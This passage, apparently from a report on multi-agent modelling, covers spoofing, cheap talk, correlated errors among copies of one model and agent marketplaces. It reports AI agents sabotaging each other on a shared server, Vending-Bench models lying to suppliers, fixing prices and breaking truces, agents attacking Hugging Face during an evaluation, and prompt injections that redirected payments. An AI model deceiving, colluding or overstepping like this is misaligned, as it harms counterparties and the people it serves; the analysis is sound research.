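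A wrong guess about another agent also does less harm in a negotiation than on a shared server. The simulated opponent's bias towards favourable answers does little harm, because an agent that expects too much has its offer refused and learns from the refusal. In the migration experiment, the agents' guesses about each other were too pessimistic, and acting on them damaged other agents' work.

Much of the success of best response in markets may come from this right to refuse. A trader can make any offer, but it can't force anyone to accept. Operators of a shared server could create similar protection by letting each agent control only its own files and processes. An agent with administrator rights over the whole machine can impose its best response on everyone else.

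### Predicting decisions from beliefs

Simulating another agent is easier if that agent acts consistently on its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, or whether a player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. They asked each model 16 separate questions about every case, three about how likely the answer was to be yes and 13 about what to decide, such as whether to vote the player out.

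The researchers then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision, the probability of choosing to act was

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \log \frac{z}{1-z}$. With a positive $\beta$, a stronger belief makes action more likely, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together set the threshold at which the model is as likely to act as not. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

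For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to need a stronger belief before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

With the best models, asking for a single probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Someone running a shared server could therefore ask an agent how likely another agent is to be hostile. If the agent answers "10%" and locks the other out anyway, its threshold for doing so is probably too low.

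Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions, and beliefs rather than goals. Many of their questions also stated how bad each kind of mistake would be, which an agent in a real conflict would have to judge for itself. Knowing which model an agent runs on also isn't enough to tell what that particular copy believes. In a further test with two models, the researchers had each model reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked it for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One of three identical agents on a server could therefore decide that a clash was an accident while the other two still suspected sabotage.

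### Modelling strangers in order to help them

An agent can also predict others so that it can fit in with them. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, a problem that Peter Stone and colleagues set out in 2010: how can an agent cooperate well with teammates it has never met and had no chance to make plans with? It observes them, works out how they are likely to act, and chooses the strategy that does most for the team,

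$$\arg\max_{\pi_i} U_{\text{team}}(\pi_i, \hat{\pi}_{-i}).$$

The only change from ordinary opponent modelling is in the payoff.

Suppose two coding agents have to write tests and documentation for a new feature. The first needs two hours for either job. The second needs three hours for the tests and two for the documentation. Ideally, the first agent writes the tests while the second writes the documentation, and both jobs are done in two hours. But the second agent always starts with the tests, and the two can't send each other messages. If the first agent follows the ideal plan, both write tests, and the documentation isn't finished until the fourth hour. If it predicts the other's habit and writes the documentation, both jobs are done in three hours.

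Samuel Barrett and Stone applied the idea to simulated football. Their agent learned to play alongside several teams that other research groups had written. When it joined an unfamiliar team, it used type-based reasoning to work out which known team the new one most resembled, and played accordingly.

Ad hoc teamwork assumes that all the agents want the same result. The agents solving maths problems could have treated each other as teammates, because all of them could succeed. The three agents sharing one backend could not have worked out which migration to help with just by being willing to help.

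An agent that meets a stranger on a shared server should therefore find out early whether both can finish their tasks, by reading the other's request or asking about it. If both can, planning around the other's habits is usually the best reply. If they can't, the agents should pause and ask the people they work for. Best response in the trader's sense is suitable when those people expect their agents to compete, as when one person is selling a used bicycle to the other.

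## False orders, false messages and claims of identity

An agent that knows others are watching may try to mislead them. A trader can post orders it doesn't want filled, and a seller can mention a rival buyer who doesn't exist. The sixth premise of the argument for transfer is that nobody does this, so the behaviour a modeller learns from is genuine. More observations usually correct a modeller's mistake about another agent, but they may not help if that agent chooses what the modeller sees.

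### Orders that nobody means to fill

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Large false bids, for example, make demand look stronger than it is. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines spoofing by this intention, outlawed it in the United States (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020).

The seller with a cost of 50 is easy to fool. Suppose the cheapest ask in the market is 68, and somebody posts four bids at 66 and then cancels them. The seller's estimate still counts these bids, even though no seller accepted them. The record now contains four bids at 66 and one rejected ask below that price, at 64, so the seller estimates a 4/5 chance of selling at 66.

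| Ask | Chance of a sale before | Expected gain before | Chance after the false bids | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.83 | 11.7 |
| 65 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.83 | 12.5 |
| 66 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest of these asks rises from 62 to 66, a price no genuine buyer has offered or paid. If the spoofer is a rival seller, it can now ask 65 and still be cheaper.

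The spoofer risks having to pay 66 for a unit it doesn't want, because the seller could gain 16 by accepting one of the four bids while they stand. Spoofers reduce this risk by cancelling quickly, or by placing their bids just behind a genuine one that other traders have to fill first.

The 1995 version of the estimate would have ignored the false bids. Counting unaccepted bids lets the trader learn more from the order book, but it also lets spoofers mislead the trader.

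Spoofing happens in real markets too. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Navinder Singh Sarao, whom US prosecutors charged with fraud and manipulation in 2015. Before the "flash crash" of May 2010, Sarao's program allegedly placed about \$200 million of orders that seemed to be bets on a falling market, then replaced or changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Later research has cast doubt on whether this caused the crash.

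Cancelled orders alone don't prove spoofing. According to one study that Wang and colleagues cite, traders cancel 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ, and the median order lasts less than a second. A trading program may also manipulate the order book without intending to. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that learning algorithms can come to do this through the sequence in which they place their orders.

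### What spoofing costs traders who learn

To measure the harm, Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders. Some traders learned from the order book using a version of the Gjerstad-Dickhaut estimate. The others made offers at a random distance from their own valuation and ignored the order book, except that some versions used the best prices on offer. Every trader in both groups had its own noisy reading of the share's value.

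A tenth of the way through each run, a spoofer began to maintain a bid for 200 units just below the best genuine bid. In the smaller markets, each side of the book normally held only about 12 orders. The simulation left out the spoofer's main risk, which is that the false bid trades, because every genuine order was for one unit and the spoofer could react instantly to any change.

The researchers ran each market with and without the spoofer, keeping everything else the same. The spoofer pushed prices up, and the learners' combined gains from trade fell by an average of 184 in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. These losses were about 1% or less of all the traders' gains. The traders who did not learn gained 19 and 40 respectively, because some of them sold to learners who paid too much.

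When most traders were learners, the effect on prices tended to grow, because each learner's higher bids seemed to confirm what the others believed. Traders who did not learn helped bring prices back down. The effect was also smaller in the markets with 65 traders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly found that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm in highly liquid markets, where trading is easier.

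Traders who learn from the order book can be fooled by false orders, so they might do better to ignore it. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting traders choose among 11 strategies, four of which involved learning from the book. They then looked for approximate equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. Without a spoofer, 16 of the 18 markets had an equilibrium with some learners. With a spoofer, 14 still did, although the share of learners was usually smaller.

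Learning from the order book therefore remained worthwhile in most markets, but it was not necessarily more profitable than ignoring the book, because when traders use both strategies in equilibrium, the two earn about the same.

Spoofing seemed to do the most damage where it led traders to stop learning from the order book. In one market with 65 traders and large swings in the share's value, about a third of the traders learned from the book when there was no spoofer. With a spoofer, the only equilibrium the researchers found had no learners, and the traders' total gains were about 5% lower. In the calmest market of that size, most traders kept learning and total gains fell by less than 1%. The search may have missed other equilibria, so the 5% is rough, but the comparison suggests that traders can lose more when they stop trusting the book than when they are fooled by it.

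### Defences against false orders

An exchange can make spoofing harder by hiding the best prices on each side of the book, which forces spoofers to place false orders further from the prices at which people trade. Wang and colleagues tested this in three types of market. Hiding one or two price levels left traders better off in two of them, but in the most volatile one, traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from the protection. A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but this took several attempts at a time and sometimes left it with units it had not meant to buy.

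Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring the second price level on each side, because false bids worked best just behind the best genuine bid. When learners did this, it removed nearly all of a spoofer's effect on prices, without lowering their payoffs when there was no spoofer. Ignoring the best price instead would have lowered a learner's payoff by 8 to 10, from about 650.

A spoofer who knows about this defence can move its orders further back. But moving them back one level cut the extra profit from spoofing by about three quarters, even against learners who ignored nothing. When traders were free to choose this defence, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains.

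Another change was to have learners offer slightly better prices than their estimates recommended. This raised their profits with or without a spoofer but didn't make them harder to fool. Traders that also ignored a price level did well on both profit and resistance to spoofing.

The defence depends on knowing where false orders are likely to be. An agent in a code repository could open ten pull requests that change the payment code, only to keep other agents away, and close them all the next day. The other agents would have no equivalent of the second price level to help them decide which pull requests to ignore. They could give more weight to finished changes, which take real work, much as the 1995 trader counted only accepted bids.

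### When a free message can inform

Unlike a false order, which carries some risk, a false message may be free to send. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything, and makes a claim the receiver can't check. Such a message affects the outcome only if it changes what the receiver does.

Cheap talk can be informative when the sender gains from being understood. Suppose two coding agents can each work on either the payment code or the search page, and their edits will clash if they choose the same one. If the first says it is starting on the payment code, the second has good reason to believe it, because a lie would cause the clash both want to avoid.

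A buyer's claim that another distributor has offered a lower price tells a supplier almost nothing on its own, because any buyer would like the supplier to believe it, whether or not it is true. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report by the AI testing company Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5 told this lie in a simulated business.

When two parties' interests only partly agree, a vague message can be believable even if an exact one wouldn't be. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such cases in 1982. Suppose an agent asks a scheduler for time on a shared server. Its job is equally likely to need anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The scheduler wants to give it exactly what it needs, but the agent always wants six minutes more. If the scheduler believed exact requests, the agent would add six minutes to every request. If the scheduler then subtracted six to compensate, the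 agent would add 12.

The agent can still truthfully say whether its job is "short", meaning under 18 minutes, or "long". The scheduler then gives each job the average for its group, 9 minutes for short jobs and 39 for long ones. For a job of exactly 18 minutes, the agent would like 24, halfway between 9 and 39. It therefore prefers 9 minutes for any shorter job and 39 for any longer one, so it never gains by lying. But if the agent wanted 15 or more extra minutes, it would always say "long", and the scheduler would learn nothing.

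### One liar among four scouts

A receiver may be able to catch a lie by comparing several sources. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether Claude models do this without being told to. In each episode, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't observe, so it relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and the model wasn't warned in its instructions that a scout might be unreliable.

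Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" does the same until one scout contradicts two others in a way that identifies it as the liar, then leaves out that scout's reports.

Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on route A is moving at 60 km/h, the liar reports 30, and traffic on route B is known to move at 55. The average of the reports for route A is 50, so an agent using "trust everyone" picks route B, which is slower. Once an agent using "learn who lies" has identified the liar, it ignores that scout's reports and picks route A.

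As the liar lied more often, the models chose routes less accurately. Claude Mythos 5 stayed the most accurate, at about 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting everyone and knowing who lies. The models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't reliably act on this without prompting. The test doesn't show how much a short warning would have helped.

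The scouts were also easier to catch than many real liars. The dishonest one followed a script, so it could not build up trust and save its lie for the most important decision. If a scout did this, "Learn who lies" would catch it only after the damage was done, and would miss a scout that lied only about routes nobody else had seen.

More suspicion does not always help. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual members knew showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To succeed, the group had to take one member's unsupported report seriously. Agents that had learned to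 dismiss any member who disagreed with the rest would probably do even worse.

### Promises in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. Each model tries to make more money than the others, whereas the scouts had no interests of their own.

The July 2026 runs included Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Ukrainian news report *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine* (Sizov, 2026) describes one of them. The models knew that their rivals were also AI models, but each used a human name that hid which model it was. All three were buying drinks for \$1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of \$2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to \$2.14.

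At \$2.15, each machine earns 65 cents a bottle. If customers always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, a machine that drops to \$2.14 while the others stay at \$2.15 earns 64 cents a bottle and sells three times as many. Every seller, even one that plans to break the agreement, therefore wants its rivals to keep to the agreed price. Sol's proposal was cheap talk, and the others could not infer from it what Sol would charge.

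Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to the management. When Opus matched the price of \$2.14, Sol complained to the management and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Every report to the management's email address got the same noncommittal reply, and nobody intervened.

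Opus discovered the lie within a day because it showed in Opus's own sales. In a simulated year, one bad day costs little and leaves plenty of time to respond. Someone who buys a used bicycle may discover a lie just as quickly but never meet the seller again.

Opus was no more reliable than Sol. Over six runs, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Sol still finished ahead. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus the highest balance, \$11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as its score in the single-player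 test.)

These runs show that capable models sometimes make agreements and break them when their task is to make money and nobody enforces the rules. They don't show how often this would happen in a real marketplace. There were only six runs, and the 11 truces are not independent, because one broken truce can lead to another in the same run. A real marketplace might ban or sue an agent's operator, which would make lying more expensive.

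The results also vary a lot between models. In the June 2026 runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the four September games in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

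### Claims of identity and staged favours

Agents can misjudge both who they are dealing with and what the other agent will do. In Arena runs from February 2026, agents misidentified each other's model family and shared information with rivals.

A claim about identity can be cheap talk too. Suppose an agent shares its suppliers' prices only with agents that run on the same model as itself. Half the agents in the market do, and all of them say so. If 80% of the others falsely say the same, an agent that makes the claim is telling the truth with probability

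$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56,$$

which is hardly better than the 50% before it said anything. If only 5% of the others lied, the probability would be 95%. But a known reward for making the claim gives them a reason to lie.

An unforgeable identifier would show which model an agent runs on, but not what its operator has told it to do. Sharing a model is also a weak reason for trust, since the agents that sabotaged each other in the migration experiment were copies of the same model.

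Staged behaviour is harder to recognise than a false claim, because the actions are real. In the earlier example, three favours in a row were enough to convince the modeller that a colleague was helpful rather than selfish. A selfish colleague that wanted access to the payment code could therefore do three small favours first. Because type-based reasoning reaches a conclusion so quickly, misleading a modeller that uses it takes little effort.

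The modeller could add a third type, a pretender that acts exactly like the helpful type until it gets access. Each favour is then equally likely from either type, so if the modeller starts by thinking a colleague is 20 times as likely to be helpful as to be a pretender, the odds will still be 20 to 1 after a hundred favours.

Watching for longer won't settle the question, but the modeller can limit what it risks. At those odds, relying on the colleague is beneficial on average if the harm from a betrayal would be less than 20 times the benefit of honest help. The modeller could let the colleague edit the documentation unsupervised but have a human review every change it makes to the payment code.

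## Many different traders and many copies of one model

The seventh premise of the argument for transfer is that the agents behave and err largely independently. If so, a modeller can predict the agents one at a time, and one agent's mistake doesn't mean the rest are making it too. Both conclusions can fail in a marketplace or codebase where most agents run on the same language model.

### Why independent errors cancel

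Many trading methods don't model traders individually. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader pools everyone's offers, and most agents in the Trading Agent Competition forecast prices without modelling each rival. One reason this works is that the errors of many independent traders partly cancel. If 100 such traders each misjudge a share's value by about \$5, some too high and some too low, the average of their estimates is typically off by only 50 cents. A method can therefore predict the market accurately even if it can't predict any single trader accurately.

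Failures average out in the same way. Suppose each of $N$ agents fails at a task with probability $p$, and the failures of any two agents have correlation $r$. The variance of the share of agents that fail is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(1+(N-1)r\big)}{N}.$$

With 100 agents and $p = 0.1$, 10% of the agents fail on average, whatever the correlation $r$. But the standard deviation of the share that fails is 0.03 if the agents are independent and about 0.21 if $r = 0.5$.

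| Correlation | Standard deviation, 100 agents | Standard deviation, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding agents makes the total much more predictable only when the correlation between them is close to zero. As $N$ grows, the variance falls only as far as $r\,p(1-p)$. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents average out their errors no better than two independent ones.

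Suppose that on half of all days the 100 agents face an identical task and all make the same decision, and on the other days they decide independently. The correlation is then 0.5, and all 100 agents fail on one day in 20. If they always decided independently, 30 or more would fail on only about one day in 40 million.

Ignoring correlation between rivals can also lead to a worse response. Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid auction values an item at 100 and faces two rivals, each equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 80. If the rivals bid independently, the best bid is about 67. But if they are copies that always bid the same amount, beating one means beating both, and the best bid is 50, which gains 31.25 on average. A bidder that models each rival perfectly but assumes they are independent will bid 67 and gain only 27.8 on average.

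### When similar funds sold together

The premise also fails in real markets. In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by quantitative methods suffered unprecedented losses. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that at least one large portfolio had to be sold quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more security. The sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings and put pressure on them to sell too.

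Borrowing makes this chain reaction possible. Suppose a fund has \$10 million of its own and borrows \$40 million, so it holds \$50 million of shares, five times its own money. If another fund's sales push the price of those shares down by 4%, the first fund loses \$2 million. It now holds \$48 million of shares but has only \$8 million of its own money, a ratio of six. To get back to five, it has to sell \$8 million of shares, which lowers the price for the next fund.

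A follow-up, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, found evidence that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. It also simulated a simple market-making strategy on transaction data. The strategy lost money in the week of August 6 but made money before and after.

These funds could have made every decision separately and still sold at the same time, because they held similar portfolios. A rival that had studied each fund's trading in calmer months might have seen no sign of this. In a shared deployment, the common factor is often easier to identify, because many of the agents may run on the same model.

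### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do many different things. Agents with the same or a similar model, scaffold and context tend to act alike even when they have a huge number of options.

In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

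Such habits do more harm when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million job requests. Sending requests more often may help one agent while the others send them rarely, but it can't help when every agent does it.

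Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

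The pricing result is weaker evidence about copies than the branch names are, because sellers running on different models could also read a public price and match it. Similar agents may also fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 16 language models on open-ended questions, such as naming a letter or a city. Some subjects earned a reward for giving the same answer as another subject, and others for giving a different one. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two players picking letters at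 random would match 3.8% of the time.

The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies tended to choose the same obscure things. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the average result. Having it write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random helped more. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, so mixing models reduces the problem without removing it.

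### Shared errors in different models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much different models have in common as traders. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainder might reflect recent price movements or analysts' opinions. Averaging over even a very large number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance in this remainder, close to the result in the example above, where the correlation was 0.5.

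The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This is suggestive, but seven models make only 21 pairs and every model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 implies.

Whether acting alike does harm depends on the information the agents share. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the information about the share's value was accurate, markets with more language-model traders had prices closer to that value. The researchers then added eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language-model traders, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction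 only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

These comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures whether agents follow misleading instructions. But the test shows why many copies of one model offer little protection against a false report. The copies mostly accepted or rejected it together, whereas independent traders might have doubted it for different reasons.

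Correlated errors weaken code review too. Suppose a coding agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, and a reviewer misjudges 10% of the changes it sees. If their errors are independent, a bad change gets through 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5\%.$$

Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor an agent, ideally one from a different family. He also warns that something in a shared environment, such as a text that many agents read, could make them all misbehave at once. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The agents may have been open to this influence because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

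Models from the same provider don't behave alike in every respect. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Models from the same provider were no more alike in which hotel chains they preferred than models from different providers. GPT-5.4 would pay \$107 a night for one more point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, would pay \$500. On the household tasks described earlier, however, models from the same family did act more alike than average. Someone who needs an independent reviewer should therefore test it on changes that the coding agent is known to get wrong, instead of judging its independence by its provider.

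### Predicting agents that think alike

Similarity between agents also helps the modeller, because what it learns about one agent may apply to many others. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used existing records of 411 people playing up to 300 rounds against one of 15 programs, and had four language models play the same programs. Each model made 90,000 choices.

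The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to find short programs that predicted each player's next move. They tested whether a program written for one player suited another by keeping its structure and refitting its numerical settings to the other player's games.

Programs written to predict Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models almost as well as those models' own programs did, even though GPT 5.1 comes from a different company than the Gemini models. The program for the open-weight GPT OSS 120B did not predict the other players well. The programs for language models were worse at predicting people than the program written for people, and that program was worse at predicting the models than their own programs were.

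To model the opponent, the human program tracked how often the opponent had played each move, whereas the Gemini programs tracked how often each move followed each previous move. The Gemini approach lets a player notice, for example, that rock usually comes after paper. A modeller that assumes a language model plays like a person may therefore underestimate how quickly the language model detects such patterns.

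This is good evidence that a form of model can transfer between agents, but a newcomer could not use the result directly, because the refitting used many games by the player being modelled. All the opponents were also programs, so the study doesn't show how well one language model predicts another while they play each other.

### Asking what oneself would do

An agent that meets a copy of itself could predict what the copy will do by asking what it would do in the copy's place, instead of fitting a model of it. If the two have the same context, the prediction should be about as reliable as the model is consistent. In the game-building experiment, an agent about to choose the name "mvp-game-loop" could have guessed that others would choose it too.

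Different contexts make this much harder. Let $M(a \mid s, x)$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$ when its context consists of a part $s$ that both agents can see and a part $x$ that only the copy can see. The best prediction is then

$$\Pr(a) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\, M(a \mid s, x).$$

Suppose a buyer and a seller of a used bicycle run on the same model. The buyer thinks the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be €120 or €160. It imagines itself as the seller and finds that it would accept €150 nine times in ten if its minimum were €120 and never if it were €160, so it should expect a 45% chance of acceptance. The buyer can predict how the seller would respond to either minimum, but the answer still depends mostly on which one is in the seller's instructions, which the buyer can't read. The copies that fought over one backend also had different instructions, and each mistook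 the others for saboteurs.

A correct prediction can become wrong when every copy acts on it. Suppose 100 agents use two equally fast servers. In the last hour, 30 used server A and 70 used server B. Any one agent on B would do best to move to A, because A would then have 31 users. But if all 70 make the same calculation, A has 100 users and B has none. An hour later, all 100 may move to B.

An agent's best response is its best strategy if the other agents' strategies stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for one trader among thousands of different ones, but when copies run the same calculation on the same data, their choices change together. If each agent on B instead moved with probability 2/7, about 20 would move, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and the load would be nearly even.

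Each agent would need its own source of random numbers, such as a tool on its machine, because copies are bad at being unpredictable to each other. Alternatively, the agents could use something that already differs between them, such as their account numbers. If only agents whose numbers end in 0 or 5 switch, all the copies can follow the same rule without all doing the same thing.

When matching is useful, an agent can reason differently from its likeness to a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and defecting alone earns 5. Suppose an agent believes that, whether it cooperates or defects, a copy will do the same with probability $q$. It then expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so cooperating looks better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

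This calculation is invalid under ordinary best response, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Decision theorists disagree about which view is right. Either way, the agent needs good evidence that the copy's context is similar enough for the two choices to be correlated.

### A marketplace that rewards the first reply

Agents that are not copies of one model can still share a harmful habit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for the one it accepts. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and a market has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

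Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price was \$20, a customer who paid \$18 for a suitable meal gained \$22, while one who paid \$15 for an unsuitable meal lost \$15.

The researchers tested models from several companies:

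- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash
- two small open-weight Qwen3 models from Alibaba

With ideal search results, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But the assistants strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first and rarely chose the third, so replying quickly gave a 10 to 30 times advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal. The bias was smallest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

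A business could exploit this by answering quickly, without modelling any particular customer. Because the assistants all share the same bias, adding more of them doesn't cancel the error. The bias may also help explain why longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the researchers provided 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. These losses suggest that the assistants often settled too soon or contacted the wrong businesses, although accepting the first good offer can be sensible when waiting has disadvantages.

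The models differed much more in how they responded to manipulation. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about rivals to their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI in ordinary text. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model often sent all payments to the manipulator when exposed to prompt injection. A mixture of models would therefore limit the damage from these attacks, but would do little about the bias towards early proposals.

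Later studies have mostly tested a different effect, the order of options on a page. Even in Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among identical businesses in a search list. In Kireyev's hotel test, five small open-weight models nearly always took the first hotel listed, but the other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that shopping agents tended to favour whichever of two products came first.

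List order affects agents' choices more when the options are otherwise identical. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical descriptions. For GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, being listed first raised a tool's share of the choices by about 72 percentage points. Claude favoured the second tool instead.

None of these later studies gave assistants complete proposals one at a time, so it is still unclear whether newer models would wait for a better one. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting proposals for a minute and then showing them together in random order.
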